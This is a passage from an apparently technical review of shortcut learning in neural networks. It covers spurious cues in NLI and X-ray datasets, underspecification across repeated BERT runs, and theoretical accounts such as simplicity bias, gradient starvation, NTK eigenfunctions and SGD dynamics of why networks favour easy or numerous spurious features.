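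Srikanth and Rudinger tested this directly in *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022). They edited premises to produce 600 test examples and checked whether a trained model would override the answer that the hypothesis alone suggested. The model could still learn to take the premise into account, even though its training data were full of cues in the hypotheses. The ImageNet networks that made little use of backgrounds are a similar case.

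Tests that hide part of the input can also miss paths. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built artificial datasets with a trivial pattern that involves both sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them can't detect it. In SNLI itself, they solved 15% of the hard examples by adding simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model. The four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues found no gain may therefore still contain shortcuts. Partial-input tests can miss paths that the data offer and can also count paths that a network doesn't use.

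### Is every word a path?

A word can be correlated with a label for good reasons, and researchers disagree about which of these correlations to call spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine: "amazing" usually praises a film, but "not amazing" does not. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should therefore carry information about the label on its own. For a task with $L$ labels, this means

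$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{L}$$

for every label $y$ and every single feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word. Any departure from this counts as an artifact of the dataset.

The definition gives a simple way to count. If a word occurs in $n$ examples and a share $\hat{p}$ of them have a certain label, one calculates

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 1/L}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{L}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\right)/n}}$$

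and flags the word if $z$ is too large to be due to chance. Suppose that 40% of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, where one-third would be expected. If the word occurs 100 times, $z$ is 1.4, which could easily be luck. If it occurs 1,000 times, $z$ is 4.5, which could not. A larger dataset therefore yields more flagged words even if the writers' habits stay exactly the same, so a raw count of significant words partly measures the size of the dataset.

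Eisenstein replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), using a toy grammar that generates labeled sentences. In this grammar, a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word would not change the label. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. For example, "not" reverses the verdict of a review, but if reviewers negate praise and criticism equally often, "not" has no correlation with the verdict. Eisenstein argues that almost every word will have some correlation with the label. Finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject, because the correlations alone do not distinguish them from the harmless ones.

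Eisenstein's position fits the definition of a spurious feature used so far, which depends on whether a correlation holds up when circumstances change. "Amazing" will probably go with praise in next year's reviews too, but crowd workers' habit of writing "sleeping" when asked for a contradiction will disappear from the data as soon as someone else writes the sentences. Both words are artifacts under the definition in *Competency Problems*, but only "sleeping" is a path partly independent of the goal in John and colleagues' sense. Still, a classifier that relies on "amazing" alone will misread "not amazing", which is the error Gardner and colleagues want to prevent.

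### What an X-ray should not reveal

Another way to find unexpected paths is to choose a label that the intended evidence cannot explain. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks in 2024 to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to ZME Science, the networks were right 73% of the time about beer and 63% about beans. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each answer was, because a network that always predicted the same answer would score 73% if that answer were true of 73% of patients. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers say the results were not "mere chance". They attribute the results to cues such as the X-ray machine's model and location.

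In related work on the same collection, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network to identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 95% of the time. The centres also differed in their patients and in those patients' outcomes. A model could therefore follow a path from the image to the centre and from the centre to the outcome. Attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, in which Hill says that a model prevented from learning one element will learn another it had previously ignored.

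Deciding that a label "should not" be predictable is a judgement. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on editing chest X-rays to find shortcuts, notes that networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and size from such images. If the same is true of knee X-rays, and men and women in the study drank beer at different rates, a network could partly predict beer drinking from anatomy. That would still be a poor basis for a diagnosis, but the path to the label would depend on the patient's body rather than the X-ray machine.

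In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. One of their neural networks correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Another separated Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency department images without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

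The hospital predicts the label very well. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5. On a mixture of images from the two hospitals, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives 0.861 without using any information from the lungs. Networks trained on one hospital's images and tested on new images from the same hospital, where ranking by hospital is useless, reached 0.750 at the NIH and 0.802 at Mount Sinai.

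Part of the difference between the hospitals may come from the labels. Software derived them from radiologists' written reports, and the Mount Sinai software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that recognises Mount Sinai images can therefore match the labels more often, because the patients there were sicker and the labelling rule was looser, without getting better at recognising pneumonia.

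Medical images offer other kinds of path. *RoentMod* lists markers of the hospital, traits of the patient, and medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in the numerical summaries that networks compute from images, cites chest drains. Doctors insert these to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung and then miss untreated patients.

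### One hundred runs of the same model

If a dataset offers several paths, a network may take one on Monday and another on Tuesday. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built a test on this idea. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Let $R(f)$ be the expected loss of a model $f$ on such data and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. The models in question then form the set

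$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le \min_{f'} R(f') + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Training and testing cannot distinguish the members of this set, so which one the developers get depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, where the most accurate model for the training data has to use spurious features. The failure in the calculation with weak cues was structural, because adding the cues to the bird's shape always improved agreement with the labels. In an underspecified problem, a model with the best score may well use only core features, but the procedure does not favour it over other models with the same score. When developers repeat the training, structural failure should produce the same defect in every run, whereas underspecification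 leads to different predictions on data that break the usual correlations. The researchers found such differences in every application they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging and language.

The most detailed evidence concerns language inference and a test called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to detect three rules of thumb that work on most of the MultiNLI training pairs they apply to:

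| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis | Wrong inference | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

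Even the 261 exceptions to the overlap rule may do little to stop a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these examples by adding a second shortcut, that a dropped negation means contradiction, without giving up the overlap rule.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that follows them scores near 100% on the first half and near zero on the second. All four models in the original study scored roughly this way. One was BERT, a language model trained first on a large body of text and then on a particular task. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the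 judge".

That was a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated it 100 times. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small final classifier. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the swapped pairs it ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

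A small test set can make runs seem to differ more than they do. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that across 1,000 runs of BERT on a different task, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of such examples. Such sampling noise cannot explain the HANS results. Each type of pair has 1,000 examples, so the noise would have a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points if a model's errors were independent.

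The runs agreed in some cases. When the premise was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the hypothesis reversed the roles, as in "The senators helped the managers", no run got more than 4% right. If every run takes the same shortcut, comparing them cannot show whether the data offered other paths to the label. The comparison finds only the rules that training reaches from different starting points, and far more rules may fit the data.

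Those rules may also fall into a few groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models and found that the runs that did relatively well on the overlap examples and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, or regions of parameter settings with low loss. This suggests that the wide spread in accuracy comes from something closer to two strategies than to a hundred.

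### When are two features one path?

The three rules in HANS are nested, because every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence uses only words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap rule therefore gives the same answers as one that follows all three. One model in the original study ignored word order, so it could not distinguish the rules. BERT could, and it did better on constituents than on subsequences, although the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the general rule together with exceptions, or that their subsequence examples were simply harder. In either case, the number of paths depends on the model as well as the data.

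The hospital images raise a different difficulty, because the number of paths depends on which change to the data we consider. Zech and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and checked which of them would identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. On average, 36 of the 49 were each sufficient. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the picture, but most regions without it were sufficient too. If the hospital stopped using tokens, a network could still identify its images from the other regions, so the regions seem to be separate paths. But if pneumonia became equally common at both hospitals and the labelling rules were the same, all 36 regions would lose their value for predicting the label at once, as if they were a single path.

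A count therefore needs a stated change in the data. Two features are separate paths if the change can break one's correlation with the label and leave the other's intact, and if the model can extract either of them without the other. Statisticians have a rough conversion for intermediate cases. If $k$ equally good cues make errors that have a correlation of $r$ with one another, the average of the cues is only as steady as the average of

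$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent cues. With $r = 0.5$, 36 cues are worth about two, and no number of cues is ever worth more than $1/r$.

Even this conversion depends on what is being measured. For the eleven cues in the earlier calculation with $r = 0.2$, the formula gives 3.7 independent cues. But their majority vote was right 95.1% of the time, which would take between five and seven independent cues. The numbers differ because the formula measures how much an average fluctuates, whereas the accuracy of a vote depends on how often more than half of the cues are wrong together.

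Estimating such correlations requires examples in which the features disagree, and ordinary datasets contain few. Ten features that are each present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways. With two classes, that makes 2,048 groups, so a dataset the size of the Waterbirds training set would average just over two pictures per group. Most groups would be empty, since spurious features tend to occur together. Researchers studying how the number of paths affects a network can avoid this problem by adding features artificially, as Sagawa and colleagues did when they pasted birds onto new backgrounds.

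## Which path does training take when several are open?

A shortcut does no harm if the network does not use it. Networks trained on all of ImageNet made little use of backgrounds, although backgrounds alone predict the class far better than chance. How well a feature predicts the label therefore cannot fully explain whether a network uses it, and most researchers look for the rest of the explanation in how easily the network can learn the feature.

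### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers noticed that networks favour easy features before they could measure ease well. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks mostly represented one feature, typically the one that a linear classifier could best decode from the untrained network. Some networks relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one because only the less predictive one was linearly related to the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) recounts these results and cites *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) for the same preference for linear features.

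Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions when complicated ones would fit the data equally well. It can be useful, since a simple rule often works better on new data than a complicated one. It does harm when the spurious feature is simpler than the core feature.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) described in *Gradient Starvation* how minimising the cross-entropy loss, of which the logistic loss is the two-class version, can capture some predictive features and leave others unlearned. In the small model of a bird classifier, this happens through the factor $q_i$, the probability given to the wrong label, which starts at 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised the score for the right label to 5, $q_i$ is $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.7%. The example then contributes about 75 times less to the gradient for the remaining features, such as the bird's shape, than it did at the start.

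Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. According to *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025), Scimeca's team inferred which cue a network used from its accuracy on data labelled by feature.

### Separating predictivity from availability

In natural images, the easiest feature may also be the one that best predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore built artificial datasets in which they could set a feature's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example has a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the value $z_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1, and within each class the two values have a correlation of 0.6. The sign of $z_i$ matches the label with probability

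$$\rho_i = \Phi(\mu_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is the feature's predictivity. The network does not see the two values themselves. It receives 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha_i$, called amplification, makes a feature account for more of the variation in the input without making it a better guide to the label. The researchers could also lower availability by nesting a feature, which means passing it through several layers of a random nonlinear network. The classifier must then undo those layers to recover it.

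Some use of the shortcut is justified, because it carries a little information that the core feature lacks. Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85. The best possible rule then gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. To find out how far a network departs from the best rule, Hermann and colleagues classified a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$ and calculated

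$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of combinations and $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the predicted class. Reliance is $+1$ for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the difference

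$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

with the optimal classifier found by linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method.

The networks were trained on 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.9, and the results were averaged over ten runs. When the core and shortcut features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it too heavily even when it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53. The pattern also held when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8.

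The bias also depended on the network's design. It grew with the number of layers when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and predictivity was 0.85. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The linear result makes sense because a linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs however many layers it has, and it can cancel a feature's amplification by giving that feature a proportionally smaller weight. As expected, networks also relied too much on a shallowly nested shortcut when the core feature was nested more deeply.

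Copying a feature also amplifies it. If an input contains $k$ exact copies of a feature in separate directions, their combined amplitude is $\sqrt{k}$ times that of one copy. These copies are a single path under the previous section's definition, so duplicating a cue makes that path easier to learn without adding a new path.

### Bigger objects and fainter watermarks

Hermann and colleagues tested the same idea in pictures, using a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature. Each object's colour depended on its feature's value, and they varied the feature's availability by changing the object's size. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 used on Waterbirds, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Wolff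 and Wolff (2022) had found a similar effect in *Signal strength and noise drive feature preference in CNN image classifiers*, using pictures of two objects with opposing labels. Size may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often fill more of a photograph than the object does.

Networks trained on Waterbirds images were also more sensitive to the background than its predictivity justified. With the bird's predictivity held at 0.99, making the background more predictive sharply reduced accuracy on birds in the "wrong" habitat. An optimal classifier would have lost far less. Hermann and colleagues then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, taking out the colour, blurring the scene or adding noise. The networks then generally relied more on the bird.

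These changes do not separate the effect of ease from the effect of the number of paths. Removing patches or colour also removes cues, and enlarging the bird makes the core feature easier to see. The artificial data avoid this problem but always contain exactly two features, so none of these experiments shows what happens when the number of paths grows.

An experiment by Tsoy and Konstantinov offers a cleaner test of ease in photographs. They blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. In 127 of every 128 training pictures the digit was chosen to match the class. For the faint version the digit had a blending weight of one quarter, and for the strong version three quarters. The cue was equally predictive in both versions and only its visibility changed. The test pictures carried random digits, so a network that relied on the digit would make mistakes:

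| Network | Error after training with random digits | Error after training with faint matching digits | Error after training with strong matching digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.1–4.3% | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| VGG-11 | 6.9–7.2% | 29.2% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.2–3.4% | 7.8% | 17.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.8–1.9% | 5.4% | 11.6% |

The stronger digit roughly doubled the error rate in all four networks. Neither predictivity nor the number of paths can explain this, so how easy each path is to learn must matter.

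### Extractability in text

Language models learn many features from general text before fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. BERT's internal representations, for example, reveal who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT failed on sentence pairs that differed only in those roles. To explain this, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that how much a model uses a feature after fine-tuning depends on how easily the feature can be extracted beforehand and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

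They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have the feature, given the model's representations. A classifier that learns to detect the feature after a few examples makes the message short. Their first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and the core feature varied:

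| Core feature | MDL of core feature (thousand bits) | MDL of spurious feature (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

When the core feature was as easy as the shortcut, the network needed only 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training sequences to stop making errors on sequences that contained a 2 but not a 1. When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept following the shortcut even when a large share of the training set contradicted it.

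Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, and a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 datasets, the core feature might be subject-verb agreement and the spurious feature sentence length. Relative extractability was again significantly correlated with how well the models did. Lovering and colleagues point out that this does not establish that extractability causes the difference. They suggest testing this directly by first training on an intermediate task to change a feature's extractability.

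Other work on language models supports this. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports experiments in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule fitted the labels equally well. It concludes that models can learn from pretraining to prefer the grammatical rule, but need abundant data to do so. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards.

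The studies of extractability assume one core feature and one spurious feature, but a single "feature" can include several cues. Lovering and colleagues group the words that give away a hypothesis's label, such as "no" and "sleeping", into one feature that is present if any of the words appears. Under the definition used here, each word is a separate path, because one writer's habits could change while other writers' habits stayed the same.

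### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Theorists have tried to derive the preference for easy features from the mathematics of training. One approach uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a very wide network this kernel hardly changes during training, so one can calculate what the network learns and how fast. The calculation splits the labels into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With squared-error loss, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to

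$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ the training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue is learned ten times as fast.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how much the predictions of linear and nonlinear two-layer networks change when one feature's availability changes slightly. By this measure, neither feature matters more in the linear network, whatever their availability, but in the nonlinear network the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$ does. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 therefore needs only about 24% more amplification than a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 to matter more. The proof relies on a simplified kernel and assumes that examples of a class differ little from one another. The difference between the features also appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias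 but little information about its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object that examples in real datasets vary a great deal. They model the data as clusters, with large clusters for examples that fit the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. Even in a linear network, directions that point towards the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence after training. If the centres $m_k$ of the clusters are at right angles, the fully trained network's output at the centre of cluster $k$ has size

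$$\frac{\pi_k \|m_k\|^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|m_k\|^2}$$

where the target is 1, $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters.

For example, two large clusters might each hold 47.5% of the examples and two small ones 2.5% each, with all centres at distance 2 from the origin. With a variance of 1, the output is 0.66 at the centre of a large cluster and 0.09 at the centre of a small one. With a variance of 0.01, the outputs are 0.99 and 0.91. Rare exceptions therefore lose most of their influence when examples are widely spread.

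This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the two results measure different things. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the linear rule with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the reliance of a rule of that kind from the network's reliance.

For real images, Lim and colleagues measured how closely a set of labels aligns with the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, "shortcut labels" aligned better than the true labels did. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. Their experiment with coloured patches on handwritten digits avoids this weakness, and there the shortcut's alignment rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel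 to a square of 49 pixels.

### When the core feature is perfect

In the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, the shortcut adds some information about the label, but in photographs it often adds none. The bird alone determines whether the label should be "waterbird", for example, so the best combined rule would give this core feature all the weight, however many cues the background offered. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why networks still use shortcuts in such cases.

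Their simplest example is a linear classifier with 300 inputs. One input always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large but matches the label's sign in only 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. After training, the classifier labeled all 1,000 training examples correctly. When the researchers tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched and about 30% of the rest.

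Puli and colleagues trace this to the loss function. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a weighted sum can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the margins and approaches the solution that satisfies

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

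This solution reaches a margin of at least 1 on every example with the smallest possible weights. The perfect feature alone would need a weight of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin on the 90% of examples that fit it. The classifier can memorise the exceptions by giving each noise input a small weight that suits them. If there are few exceptions and many noise inputs, using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights overall than using the perfect feature.

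The theorem behind this argument requires the number of inputs $d$ to be at least a constant times $k\log(3n)$, where $k$ is the number of exceptions among $n$ examples. The shortcut's scale must also exceed a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. The classifier does not need more parameters than examples, and in the experiment it had fewer.

If the loss causes shortcut learning, a different loss should reduce it. Puli and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the perfect feature. They designed losses that fall as the margin grows towards a threshold and rise beyond it. On several image and text tasks, these losses reduced shortcut use without labels for the shortcut, and performed as well as or better than two-stage training methods that need more computation.

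Lim and colleagues reply that large margins cannot be the only cause. They show that a strong penalty on large scores produces the same decision boundary as squared-error loss, and that shortcuts influence this boundary too. Puli and colleagues used different data. In their example, the core feature has the same size in every picture, so a weighted sum can give all examples equal margins. No weighted sum can do this for the clusters of Lim and colleagues, where the examples vary around their centres.

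### How a learned shortcut suppresses the signal

The kernel calculations leave out an important part of training, because they treat the network's features as fixed. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a network that learns its features. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is

$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

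This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are equal. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger spurious correlation.

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples. Training goes through these phases:

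1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The weight on $x_3$ then grows exponentially. The weights for the signal, $x_1x_2$, can also grow exponentially, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from $x_3$.
3. For the rest of training, the shortcut grows more slowly because the network already classifies most examples correctly. Those examples now contribute very little to the gradient, and this suppresses the signal.

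If the correlation is strong enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions as $d$ grows. This happens even when the network has about as many examples as it would need to learn the signal if $x_3$ were absent. The shortcut therefore prevents the network from learning a signal it would otherwise have learned, a pattern Pezeshki and colleagues called gradient starvation.

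The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as $d$ grows. When the share is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified model of a single hidden unit. In simulations with enough exceptions, some units picked up the signal after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. The simplified model gives the time at which the signal overtakes the shortcut as

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

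where $s_0$ is the signal's initial strength. With $s_0 = 0.01$, this takes 4.7 times as long when 1% of examples are exceptions as when 10% are. A network may therefore depend on a shortcut because its developers stopped training too early. That fits the low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

### Does batch size decide?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about SGD. The paper treats each training example as a player that can push the parameters towards either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population, and a few players switch at random. The game has two equilibria, one in which all examples support the core feature and one in which all support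 the shortcut.

Which equilibrium lasts depends on how many examples go into each training step. In the long run, the model relies on the shortcut if every step uses the whole training set, but on the core feature if steps use small batches. A small batch may by chance contain mostly examples that support the core feature, and relying on that feature works well in such a batch.

This looks like the opposite of the XOR result, in which SGD learns the shortcut, but the two theories make different assumptions and could both be right about their own settings. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume batches so large that chance differences between them hardly matter, which makes their training resemble training on the whole set. Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, whereas in the XOR model the part for the signal may never form.

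Li and colleagues' experiments give limited support to their theory. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the pictures and digit class for 17%, which may explain why networks learned colour first. The network's internal gradients separated the pictures by digit class with batches of 128 and by colour with full batches. Test accuracy was 98.06% for small batches and 97.10% for full ones. But colour and label were linked in the test pictures just as in the training pictures, so these scores are a poor measure of shortcut use. Since colour alone would give 90%, both networks must also have relied on the digits.

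### Where in the network the shortcut forms

Tsoy and Konstantinov asked which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They divided networks into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel, one on ordinary data and one on data with a spurious correlation. The copies shared some blocks and differed in the others. Comparing their errors on clean test images shows how much of the damage comes from the shared blocks.

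The damage was spread over more than one block. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, and the final blocks mostly lost the core feature. The location also varied with the kind of shortcut. The digit in the corner entered in early blocks, while the link between gender and hair colour in celebrity photographs entered in late ones.

The last layer was especially important. When the researchers trained only that layer on clean data, and the others on data in which the shortcut nearly always matched the label, 67 to 88% of the extra errors disappeared. The earlier layers had therefore kept much of the information needed to recognise the object, but the last layer did not use it. The networks had first been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the core features there. In the XOR model, which starts from random weights, a strong shortcut stops the network from learning the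 core feature at all.

### More paths of the same ease

None of these accounts was designed to predict what happens when spurious features become more numerous but no easier to learn. The mathematics behind the rival view suggests that the effects of features add up, so the extra cues could matter. On the strictest version of that view, however, they should change nothing, because a network learns the easiest feature and neglects the rest.

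The first step of gradient descent shows this. In a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero, a feature with amplitude $a_j$ that is right with probability $p_j$ contributes to the new score in proportion to

$$a_j^2\,(2p_j - 1)$$

Doubling a cue's amplitude therefore has the same effect on the total as using four cues instead of one. If a shape is right 95% of the time and cues with half its amplitude are right 80% of the time, each cue contributes 0.15 and the shape contributes 0.9. Seven such cues together can outweigh the shape, although each is harder to learn and less predictive. If the linear classifier trains until it reaches the best combined rule, only the number and predictivity of the cues matter, not their amplitude.

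One can extend the eigenfunction and XOR results in the same spirit. Suppose that there are several equally easy cues, each right 90% of the time and making errors independently of the others for a given label. Because all of them are correlated with the label, they are also correlated with one another, and their sum forms a leading eigenfunction of the linear kernel. Leaving aside the variance within clusters and the core feature, its eigenvalue is $1 + 0.64(k-1)$ times that of a single cue. For the XOR model, one can treat a majority vote of the cues as the shortcut and its errors as the exceptions:

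| Number of cues | Examples the vote gets wrong | Eigenvalue relative to one cue | Time until the signal overtakes, relative to one cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6 | 5.3 |

These are rough extrapolations, since the XOR analysis covers only one spurious feature and a network might not learn the vote. They still show how more paths could favour shortcuts even if no path became easier. The network would learn the vote faster than any single feature in it, and fewer examples would contradict the vote.

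The argument of Puli and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. With three cues instead of one, a classifier has 72% fewer exceptions to memorise, so it needs fewer noise inputs. But their theorem also requires the shortcut's scale to be 1.9 times as large. For text, the account of Lovering and colleagues predicts that a classifier will use each cue as much as before if the cue's extractability and counterexamples stay the same. It predicts more use of the cues as a group if examples that contradict the group become rarer. The game between examples covers only one shortcut, so it gives no prediction here.

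## Does more diverse training data reduce shortcut use?

Examples that contradict a shortcut should weaken it, whether networks favour paths because they are numerous or because they are easy. Developers who want such examples often hear that they need more diverse data. "More diverse" can mean more examples, more sources, or more variation in how spurious features relate to the labels.

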